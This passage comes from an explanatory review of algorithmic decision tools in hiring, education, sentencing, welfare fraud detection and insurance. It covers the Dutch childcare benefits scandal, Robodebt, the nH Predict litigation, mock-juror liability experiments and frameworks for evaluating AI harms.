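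People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but none appeared in the data at any stage over five years. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while cleaning the data. Their complete absence looks more like a limit in the data or the registration process than the result of thousands of separate biased choices, but the audit cannot settle the question without the missing records.

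The shortlisting gap between men and women also narrowed, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the model or trying to correct the disparity. She concludes that organisations should monitor their systems continuously, with support from outside evaluators. The changing gap supports that advice, although firms like hers would gain work from it. Saving the search terms and the reasons for each shortlist would cost much less, and evaluators would need those records to explain any gaps they found.

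### What a college can change when a vendor controls the model

An organisation that discovers a disparity may be unable to correct its cause. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses software to predict which students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. In earlier fieldwork, its data scientists told researchers that they could not adjust the algorithms the software selected, and could try to improve a model only by adding data.

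Colleges in this position can still adjust the model's output, either by moving the threshold for flagging a student or by changing some predictions according to the student's demographic group. McConvey and colleagues tested six published methods for doing this. They could not run the methods on the vendor's system, so they trained a replica of the same general type on the college's data and treated it as a black box. The final tests used data on 42,138 students.

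One method estimates how biased each prediction is and reverses those whose estimated bias is above a limit. The table shows the results when the researchers used it to make predictions for men and women more equal. A struggling student is one who did not complete the programme in the time allowed, and the model missed a struggling student if it predicted that they would complete it in time.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
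|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for help | 12.2% | 3.7% |
| Men flagged for help | 23.0% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Struggling women missed | 56.1% | 83.7% |
| Struggling men missed | 40.6% | 73.4% |
| Difference | 15.5 points | 10.3 points |

Both differences shrank, so a manager checking a fairness dashboard would see progress. But the model now missed far more struggling students of both sexes, and advisers would not have known to call them. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that bring the groups' metrics closer together while the errors affecting students persist or get worse. They do not mean that anyone intends to deceive.

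Two of the methods helped the wrong group because the researchers had set them up to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged and predict success for more of its members. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method raised the international figure to 95.6%, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

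McConvey and colleagues say this failure persists because vendor control leaves colleges unable to detect or override it. The evidence for that explanation is weaker. They found the problem using group labels and student outcomes that the college already had, and the gap narrowed when they based one of the methods on observed disparities instead of group size. A college with a competent analyst could have done the same, though it could not have changed the model's internal parameters or what the vendor had designed it to optimise.

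Flagging similar shares of different groups was possible but impractical. One method set a separate threshold for each group, aiming to predict success for half of its students. This meant flagging about half of all students, but the researchers estimate that advisers can handle only 8% to 25%.

The results come from one college, and nobody has compared the replica's predictions with those of the real system, so the exact error rates may not apply to any vendor's product. But the study shows that a college can make its metrics more equal without helping more of the students who need it.

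### Judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania spent nearly a decade developing a risk assessment tool for sentencing, but judges almost entirely ignored it. The tool estimates the risk that someone will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. It was supposed to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences and so reduce the prison population. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials across the state. Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

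Most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and even some who were enthusiastic about risk assessment in general dismissed this tool, so distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Years of public opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to remove the most controversial features, including the display of risk scores. In the final version, the tool only advised judges to order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a report written by a probation officer. In many counties, judges learned little from these reports that they could not learn by talking to the defendant. In others, the reports already included a different risk assessment.

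Following the advice could also have done harm. A report can take 60 days, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation officers told Pruss they had feared a large number of requests and were relieved when this did not happen.

The interviews explain why the tool had no effect, by showing whether judges had considered its advice and rejected it or had never seen it. Court data alone could have shown the lack of effect, as the commission's own initial analysis did, but not the reason for it. Interviews are weaker evidence of how common each reason is, because people may make their decisions sound better than they were, and 23 interviews cannot represent every court in the state. Pruss developed her questions with a group that campaigns against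 life imprisonment, and she supports abolishing tools that predict reoffending. But the commission also found no effect, which makes it less likely that her sympathies shaped the main result.

Pruss cites a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who answered calls about child neglect and had an algorithm's recommendations to consider. The staff considered each case as a whole and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. As a result, the difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation was smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. Pruss also describes ethnographies in which police officers, prosecutors and judges resisted predictive tools because they feared that managers would use them to monitor their work. Resistance can therefore protect the public or shield staff from scrutiny, and an override rate does not distinguish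 between the two.

A tool that nobody uses may still affect an institution. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state to adopt a risk assessment in 2010, and the tool fulfilled that order. Pruss argues that this gave a false impression that the state was acting against mass incarceration, and used money and attention that could have gone to measures such as ending cash bail. Her interviews do not show that the state would otherwise have adopted those measures.

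### What people think of human and automated decisions

People affected by a decision may object to how an organisation made it as well as to the result. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans online about this. They recruited participants through Prolific between April and August 2025 and randomly assigned each one to a scenario about a prison sentence, a mortgage, a job application or medical insurance. Participants rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an employee to make the assessment, and how acceptable it would be for an automated system to make it, then explained their views in their own words.

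| Scenario | Found human assessment acceptable | Found automated assessment acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

Participants significantly preferred the human in every scenario except insurance. The preference was strong for jobs and mortgages and weaker for prison sentences, where fewer than half found even the human assessment acceptable.

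Many written answers were about circumstances that data might not capture. One participant pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history without being bad borrowers. Others thought a person could recognise when someone with a troubled past had changed. Participants also saw risks in human judgement, including prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas, and some valued automated systems because they have no emotions.

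Participants worried that nobody would notice if a system used wrong information. One wrote that it would be hard to understand why a system had produced a particular risk assessment, and therefore hard to appeal against it. Bosri and colleagues conclude that people preferred human decisions because of concerns about accountability and complex situations. But these concerns come from written comments, and participants did not rate accountability or the chance to be heard, so the survey can't show how much either contributed to the preference.

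Research on fair procedures suggests that being heard matters to people. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes an appeal as a form of "voice" and the right to have a human handle an application from the start as a form of "exit". One hypothesis behind its experiment is that job seekers value an independent bias audit less than an appeal, an opt-out or human involvement. An audit may improve a system for a whole group, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant a new review of her own application.

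Participants in the survey also had to choose between accuracy and fairness. In the prison scenario, 80% preferred a more accurate system even if it was moderately or strongly biased, as did 68% in the job scenario. These answers don't establish that the public approves of discrimination. The hypothetical bias favoured people with brown hair, a trait chosen to avoid bringing in views about real social groups. Several participants said that favouring one group was less bad than marginalising another, although the two have much the same result in a competition for jobs. Many also regarded an inaccurate decision as unfair in itself.

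These answers show which arrangements people say they would accept in a hypothetical case, so they do not establish whether human decisions are actually more considerate or easier to appeal. A rejected applicant who prefers a human recruiter may still receive a form letter that gives no reasons.

### Has AI made institutions worse?

A claim of decline needs a comparison with earlier practice, which is mostly missing. The audit found that Barcelona Activa kept no record of why analysts left candidates off a shortlist, but its analysts may not have recorded their reasons before they had the platform either, so the finding does not show that the software is to blame. Similarly, an official who cannot explain a score today may have relied on an unexplained hunch in the past.

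Repeated rejection has the strongest evidence of the institutional effects, because researchers have followed the same applicants across several employers that used the same vendor's models. It is still unclear how often these rejections keep people out of work longer. People lose some discretion wherever software decides which cases they see, but how much they lose varies. Barcelona's analysts chose their own search terms and shortlists, and Pennsylvania's judges gave up almost no discretion.

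The claim that agencies come to care only about what they can score remains conjecture. Testing it would require following several agencies from before they adopt a tool, along with similar agencies that don't adopt one. Researchers could count how many decisions included written reasons specific to the case, how many appeals succeeded, and how staff divided their time between checking claims and helping people make them. The agencies would have to start keeping those records before adopting the tool.

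## Who answers for the harm in inquiries, lawsuits and mock juries

A family that loses its benefits because of a wrong flag may want its money back, and may also want someone to answer for what happened. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, co-author of the work on system-level bureaucracies, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

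An agency that publishes a report on its fraud tool has explained itself, but it isn't accountable if nobody can question the report. If the agency dismisses a caseworker after a scandal, somebody has faced consequences, but a family whose payments stopped may still not know why.

### How responsibility gets lost

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" from political theory to software. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find one who did enough, knowingly enough, to take the blame. In the benefits agency, the vendor trained the model, a manager set the threshold and a caseworker accepted the flag. Gitau asks whether responsibility for a misdiagnosis lies with the clinician for not checking the recommendation, the developer for an overconfident model, or the hospital for lacking safeguards. Nissenbaum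 was writing about ordinary computer programs, so the problem doesn't depend on machine learning.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, and in those cases, he argued, nobody can fairly be blamed. This is a stronger claim than Nissenbaum's, which is that responsibility is spread over too many people.

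In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can land on the wrong person. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447. The caseworker would be in this position if the agency gave her two minutes per file and then blamed her for failing to catch the tool's mistakes.

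Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that human choices, not the complexity of the technology, determine whether a responsibility gap appears. Somebody decides to deploy a system whose behaviour they can't predict, and lawmakers can make that person or organisation answer for the results. The law already makes employers pay for some harms they didn't personally cause. On this view, a gap is a failure to assign duties, not a new moral problem.

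A defender of Matthias could reply that such a rule settles who pays without showing that anyone was at fault. The distinction is real, but it matters less for most AI-assisted decisions, because an agency can test a fraud model before using it, fix it between updates, and decide who will review its mistakes. If nobody had those duties, the agency's managers are at fault for not assigning them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

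The Dutch Tax Administration wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents who had received childcare benefits, and treated many of them as fraudsters. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model scored each application, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this use unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed flagged applications were not told why the model had given them a high score. An official who doesn't know what to look for may search the whole file for any fault, and she cannot tell when nationality contributed to the score.

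Parents got into trouble through a special anti-fraud team as well as through the model. The team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to parents who used them. The National Ombudsman's report on one such investigation, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), found that the Tax Administration had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. It had stopped their benefits before establishing whether they had done anything wrong, asked for evidence without making clear what was missing, and taken far too long over their objections. An official advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2019 that these families had faced "institutional bias".

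*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, concluded that the Tax Administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Responsibility was harder to assign because so many institutions shared it, but the committee could still identify what several of them had done. Parliament had passed a law without a hardship clause, officials had applied it rigidly, and judges had upheld their decisions for years.

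The government resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a payment from one public body to another. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each and relief from debts, but almost 70,000 people applied, and many waited years for a decision. By Bovens's standard, ministers eventually explained themselves and faced consequences, but for years the tax office had refused to tell parents what they had supposedly done wrong.

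### Separating the model from the law

The largest debts came from an "all-or-nothing" rule. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the Tax Administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit.

Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €9,000, and a parent could prove only €11,000 of the costs. Under a proportional rule, she would have had to repay a twelfth of the benefit, or €750. The all-or-nothing rule meant she had to repay all €9,000. If officials also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, she could not get an affordable payment plan. Once someone had noticed the unproven €1,000, no change to the risk model would have reduced her debt.

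The model affected who was likely to face the rule. In a hypothetical case, two groups have 1,000 parents each, and 10% of each group have this small gap in their records. Officials check 5% of the first group and 15% of the second because the model gives the second group higher scores. If the model detects the gaps no better than chance, officials find five parents with a gap in the first group and fifteen in the second.

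| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Parents checked | 50 | 150 |
| Parents with a gap found | 5 | 15 |
| Reclaimed under a proportional rule | €3,750 | €11,250 |
| Reclaimed under the all-or-nothing rule | €45,000 | €135,000 |

The second group pays three times as much as the first under either rule because of the model. The law and the recovery policy make both groups pay twelve times as much under the all-or-nothing rule as under the other. Removing nationality from the model would have made the burden more equal but left each affected family with the same debt.

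Even the harshness of the law was partly a matter of interpretation. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, had accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reinterpreted the law, which parliament had not changed, and allowed the Tax Administration to reclaim a proportionate amount. The real records don't allow a clean division like the one in the table, because they don't show how many of the parents would have escaped scrutiny without the model.

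### Robodebt had no learning model

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the incomes benefit recipients reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the person gave no satisfactory explanation, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

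Averaging works only when income is steady. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as if she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, or A$13,000 in total.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the government largely removed this human check, which could have caught the error. It left most of the work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from years earlier.

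The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that using averages this way would be inconsistent with the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Matthias's gap cannot explain what went wrong, because simple arithmetic was enough to predict what the system would do, and some officials had warned their superiors about it.

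The Federal Court heard in a class action that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed to pay refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission used a sealed chapter of its report to refer several people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached their code of conduct. Most of the twelve had already left the public service, which limited the penalties they could face.

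The Dutch model had a discriminatory input, and Robodebt had a bad averaging rule. But in both countries, officials made people prove their innocence, acted on debts before checking them properly, and took years to respond to evidence that the policy was wrong. Rules that cover only machine learning would not have applied to Robodebt.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The Dutch and Australian inquiries could compel officials to give evidence, and both have finished. The lawsuit over nH Predict is ongoing, so most claims about the tool are still allegations.

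UnitedHealth is an American insurer that runs Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded, privately run health plans for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient would need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by an industry critic for HEALTH CARE un-covered, says the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others.

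The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse payment. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* describes reporting by the health news organisation STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Such a target could remove most of a professional's discretion even without a rule against overrides, although it would leave more room if it applied to an average over many patients.

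UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes these decisions. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't decide whether a stay is still necessary, a doctor reviews the case individually, and only these doctors can refuse coverage. The company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. It also says coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. So even on the company's account, a prediction of a short stay could lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of refusal.

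#### The 90% error rate

The most widely repeated figure in the case is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this comes from the complaint's claim that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the other 99,800 were correct. Patients with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% success rate on appeal may be well above the true error rate. An appeal can also succeed because the patient supplies new documents, even if the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The figures are still a serious concern, because a company that loses most appeals can save money as long as hardly anyone appeals.

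#### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, including negligence, because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of an implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The plaintiffs allege that these descriptions did not mention artificial intelligence, according to his ruling, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. In June 2025 he confirmed that the surviving claims concern only whether the company broke the terms of those documents.

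The court can therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, but it won't rule on whether each patient needed more care. An insurer whose documents mentioned an algorithm might be harder to sue on this ground, even if it treated patients the same way.

In this case, UnitedHealth argued that requests for records on the tool's design, employees' pay and discipline, and its internal AI review board were irrelevant or too burdensome. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the plaintiffs' requests, fully or partly, in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that the order covers records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, but the order doesn't establish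 that the company did so.

In early October 2026, the case was still in its preliminary stages, and no court had yet found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September. The *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no verdict and no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

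### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Courts have decided few cases about professionals who rejected an AI's advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. 652 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

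| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was not statistically significantly lower than with no AI.

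Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. The researchers suggest that thinking about the AI's imperfections made people more forgiving of human ones. "People often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic", Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Another possible reason is that participants concluded the bleed was very hard to see, because an AI that is wrong in only 1% of its all-clears had missed it.

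#### Reading the scan before seeing the AI

A follow-up preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether it matters if the radiologist interprets a scan before seeing the AI's result. Its 282 participants read about a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag. The patient then received a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The others read that she had first interpreted it alone and then looked again with the result.

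Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice (74 of 140, or 52.9%) than when she had read it once (106 of 142, or 74.7%), even though she missed the bleed again on the second reading. They seem to have been judging how carefully she worked as well as whether she was right.

This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors decide before they see the AI's advice, whether or not doing so improves their decisions. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein (2026) describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

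#### When either choice could be wrong

In the radiology experiments, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used a different design, in which the patient was harmed whatever the doctor did. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury.

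Participants read about a cancer patient whose doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended standard care, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. The German doctors gave averages of 6.03 and 5.31.

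That comparison mixes the effect of rejecting advice with the effect of giving non-standard care, because a doctor who rejects standard advice does both. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment separates the two effects.

| Average American rating | AI had recommended this treatment | AI had recommended the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

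The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either treatment. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from standard care. In this study, when the AI recommended the non-standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) about equally, so a doctor had little legal reason to refuse. But the AI's effect was small on a seven-point scale, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than two-fifths of participants under rules they had set in advance.

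All these experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants read a short text alone, heard no competing experts and did not have to agree on a verdict with other jurors. They also judged only the doctor, so the results can't show whether jurors would shift blame from a vendor or hospital to the nearest human, as the idea of a moral crumple zone predicts. Opinions about AI may also change, although Tacconelli and colleagues found much the same pattern among Americans in data from 2023 and 2024 as the 2021 study did.

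### How fear of blame can produce deference

A radiologist who has seen these results has a reason to follow an AI's alarm even when she thinks it is false. Suppose she cares only about lawsuits and orders another scan whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is at least 10%. The AI's alarm makes a jury about 1.3 times as likely to side against her if she turns out to be wrong (72.9 / 56.3). If the cost of another scan is unchanged, her threshold should fall to 7.7%. Patients whose risk she estimates at 8% or 9% then get an extra scan because of her legal position, although her medical opinion is the same. Albright gives a similar explanation for why judges followed lenient bail recommendations.

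Some deference to an alarm is reasonable, because the alarm is evidence of a bleed. Fear of liability pushes the doctor to defer more than that evidence justifies, which can also hurt patients. A stroke patient with a false alarm for a brain bleed might go without a drug that would have helped. If half the AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who accepted all of them would put many patients at that risk. Bernstein's experiments did not test how jurors would judge a doctor who caused harm by following a false alarm.

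The incentive also weakens the usual argument for human oversight. A hospital keeps a doctor in charge because she may notice when the AI is wrong, but she takes a personal risk each time she acts on an error she notices. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI leads to a bad outcome, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

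Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for CSET, describes NarxCare, which gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. The company behind it says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But many states require prescribers to check the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who feared losing their licences relied heavily on the scores and prescribed less, even to patients with a legitimate need. The study doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the surveillance, and surveillance alone might have led doctors to prescribe less.

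The experiments suggest two ways to reduce the pressure. A court could hear the AI's error rates, and a hospital could record the doctor's opinion before she sees the AI's. The first works only if someone has measured those rates in a comparable setting, and vendors do not always share such tests. An institution could also take responsibility for checking whether its staff can oversee the tool, as Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, has proposed. The whole burden would then not fall on the doctor who happened to be on duty.

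### What cases show about how harm happens

Hoffmann uses records like these to classify how AI systems cause harm. She and her colleagues at CSET studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of over 1,200 reported harms and near misses. She identified six mechanisms, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

Three of the mechanisms are intentional, with people designing a system to do harm, misusing one built for another purpose, or attacking one. The other three are closer to the harms of AI-assisted decisions. An AI failure is an error, malfunction or biased output. A failure of human oversight occurs when people miss a problem they were supposed to catch. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

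The software Arkansas used to allocate home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. An accuracy test could have caught these errors earlier.

The British government's cancellation of thousands of visas shows how oversight can fail despite a formal check. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit their English test, and the software marked 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a test invalid. Reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government used those results to cancel visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias was a likely cause,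 but says it is unclear whether the reviewers had any relevant training. A reviewer who couldn't compare voices reliably would have had little basis for disagreeing with the software.

The categories overlap, and some depend on what people intended. The Dutch case involved a biased model, officials who could not see the reasons for a flag, and a recovery policy that would have been harsh even without the other two. When the evidence about intention is unclear, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case and UnitedHealth would put the case in different categories, and the company's internal records may eventually show who is closer to the truth.

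Cases are useful for showing the order of events. An inquiry can obtain emails, legal advice and sworn testimony, and establish that officials received a warning in one year and acted on it in a later one. Experiments can't recover that kind of history. A single well-documented case also proves that a safeguard, such as a rule that two people must agree, can fail.

The incidents in the database are poor evidence of how often these harms happen. Hoffmann points out that the database relies on journalism and therefore overrepresents incidents that attract attention. Suppose one tool leads to 10 wrongful arrests, of which journalists report eight, and another leads to 1,000 small cuts in care, of which they report five. The database would make the first tool look like the bigger problem. It also doesn't count decisions that went well, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate of incidents per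 use. The database gained 279 incidents in the first part of 2025, but that could reflect wider use of AI, more reporting or more harm per use.

Hoffmann expects the database to understate integration harm in particular, because such harm is less spectacular than deliberate misuse. Some harms never become incidents because journalists have no single event to report, as when a doctor gradually loses her skill or an agency stops writing down its reasons.

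## Assessment frameworks and legal duties

An organisation can look for these harms before they turn into incidents by examining a tool and the work surrounding it. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, and lawmakers have begun to require some of them. The methods differ in what the assessor does and what the assessment produces. There is little evidence so far that any of them reduces harm.

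### What evaluators measure

Galdón-Clavell's account of the Barcelona audit cites a 2023 framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that divides AI evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system can do by itself, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effect on institutions and society. In the benefits agency, testing the fraud model on 1,000 old claims belongs to the capability layer. An experiment on whether caseworkers accept false flags belongs to the human interaction layer, and a study of whether the agency still gives families reasons for its decisions belongs to the systemic impact layer.

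Sorting an organisation's tests in this way shows an assessor which tests are missing. If all twelve of the agency's tests concern the model, the agency learns nothing from them about its caseworkers. Sorting tests by layer doesn't show the agency how to run the missing ones, and the tests won't help anyone unless managers act on the results.

Weidinger and colleagues argued that evaluators concentrate on the first layer, and a later review suggests the same. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness and transparency, and recorded which part of the system each one examines.

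| Part of the system | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% |
| Output | 337 | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 201 | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures examine several parts. A quarter of the measures involve users, but 81 of those 201 concern trust, which predicts behaviour poorly. Participants in the hiring experiment, for example, followed recommendations they considered poor. Other measures record how often users accept the AI's suggestions but do not distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

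Measures cover the third layer, harms to society, less fully. Rismani and colleagues linked 205 measures to these harms. All 205 concern either a loss of information, such as explanations that people can't understand, or damage to the environment. None concerns cultural, economic or political effects.

The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to later harm to users. Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for judging the result. An agency might learn that its system's explanations score 0.7 for faithfulness to the model, but not whether 0.7 is good enough. The review covered computing papers from before late 2023, so it would have missed much of the work on reliance in medicine and human factors. Its findings describe the habits of one research community, though companies and regulators use many of that community's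 measures.

### Deciding whether to build the tool

Evaluators usually begin after a model is built. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams should ask earlier whether the idea is sound. It defines a mismatch as a gap between the performance a task needs and the performance a team can realistically expect.

The study started from 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 case studies from industry. It excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfakes. Five researchers listed possible causes of failure for each case and met weekly for a year to group the causes into seven factors. They turned each factor into a three-by-three matrix with one variable on each axis.

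| Matrix | What the team compares |
|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance, and the minimum needed to be useful and avoid harm |
| Disparate performance | The expected gap between groups, and how important it is to avoid one |
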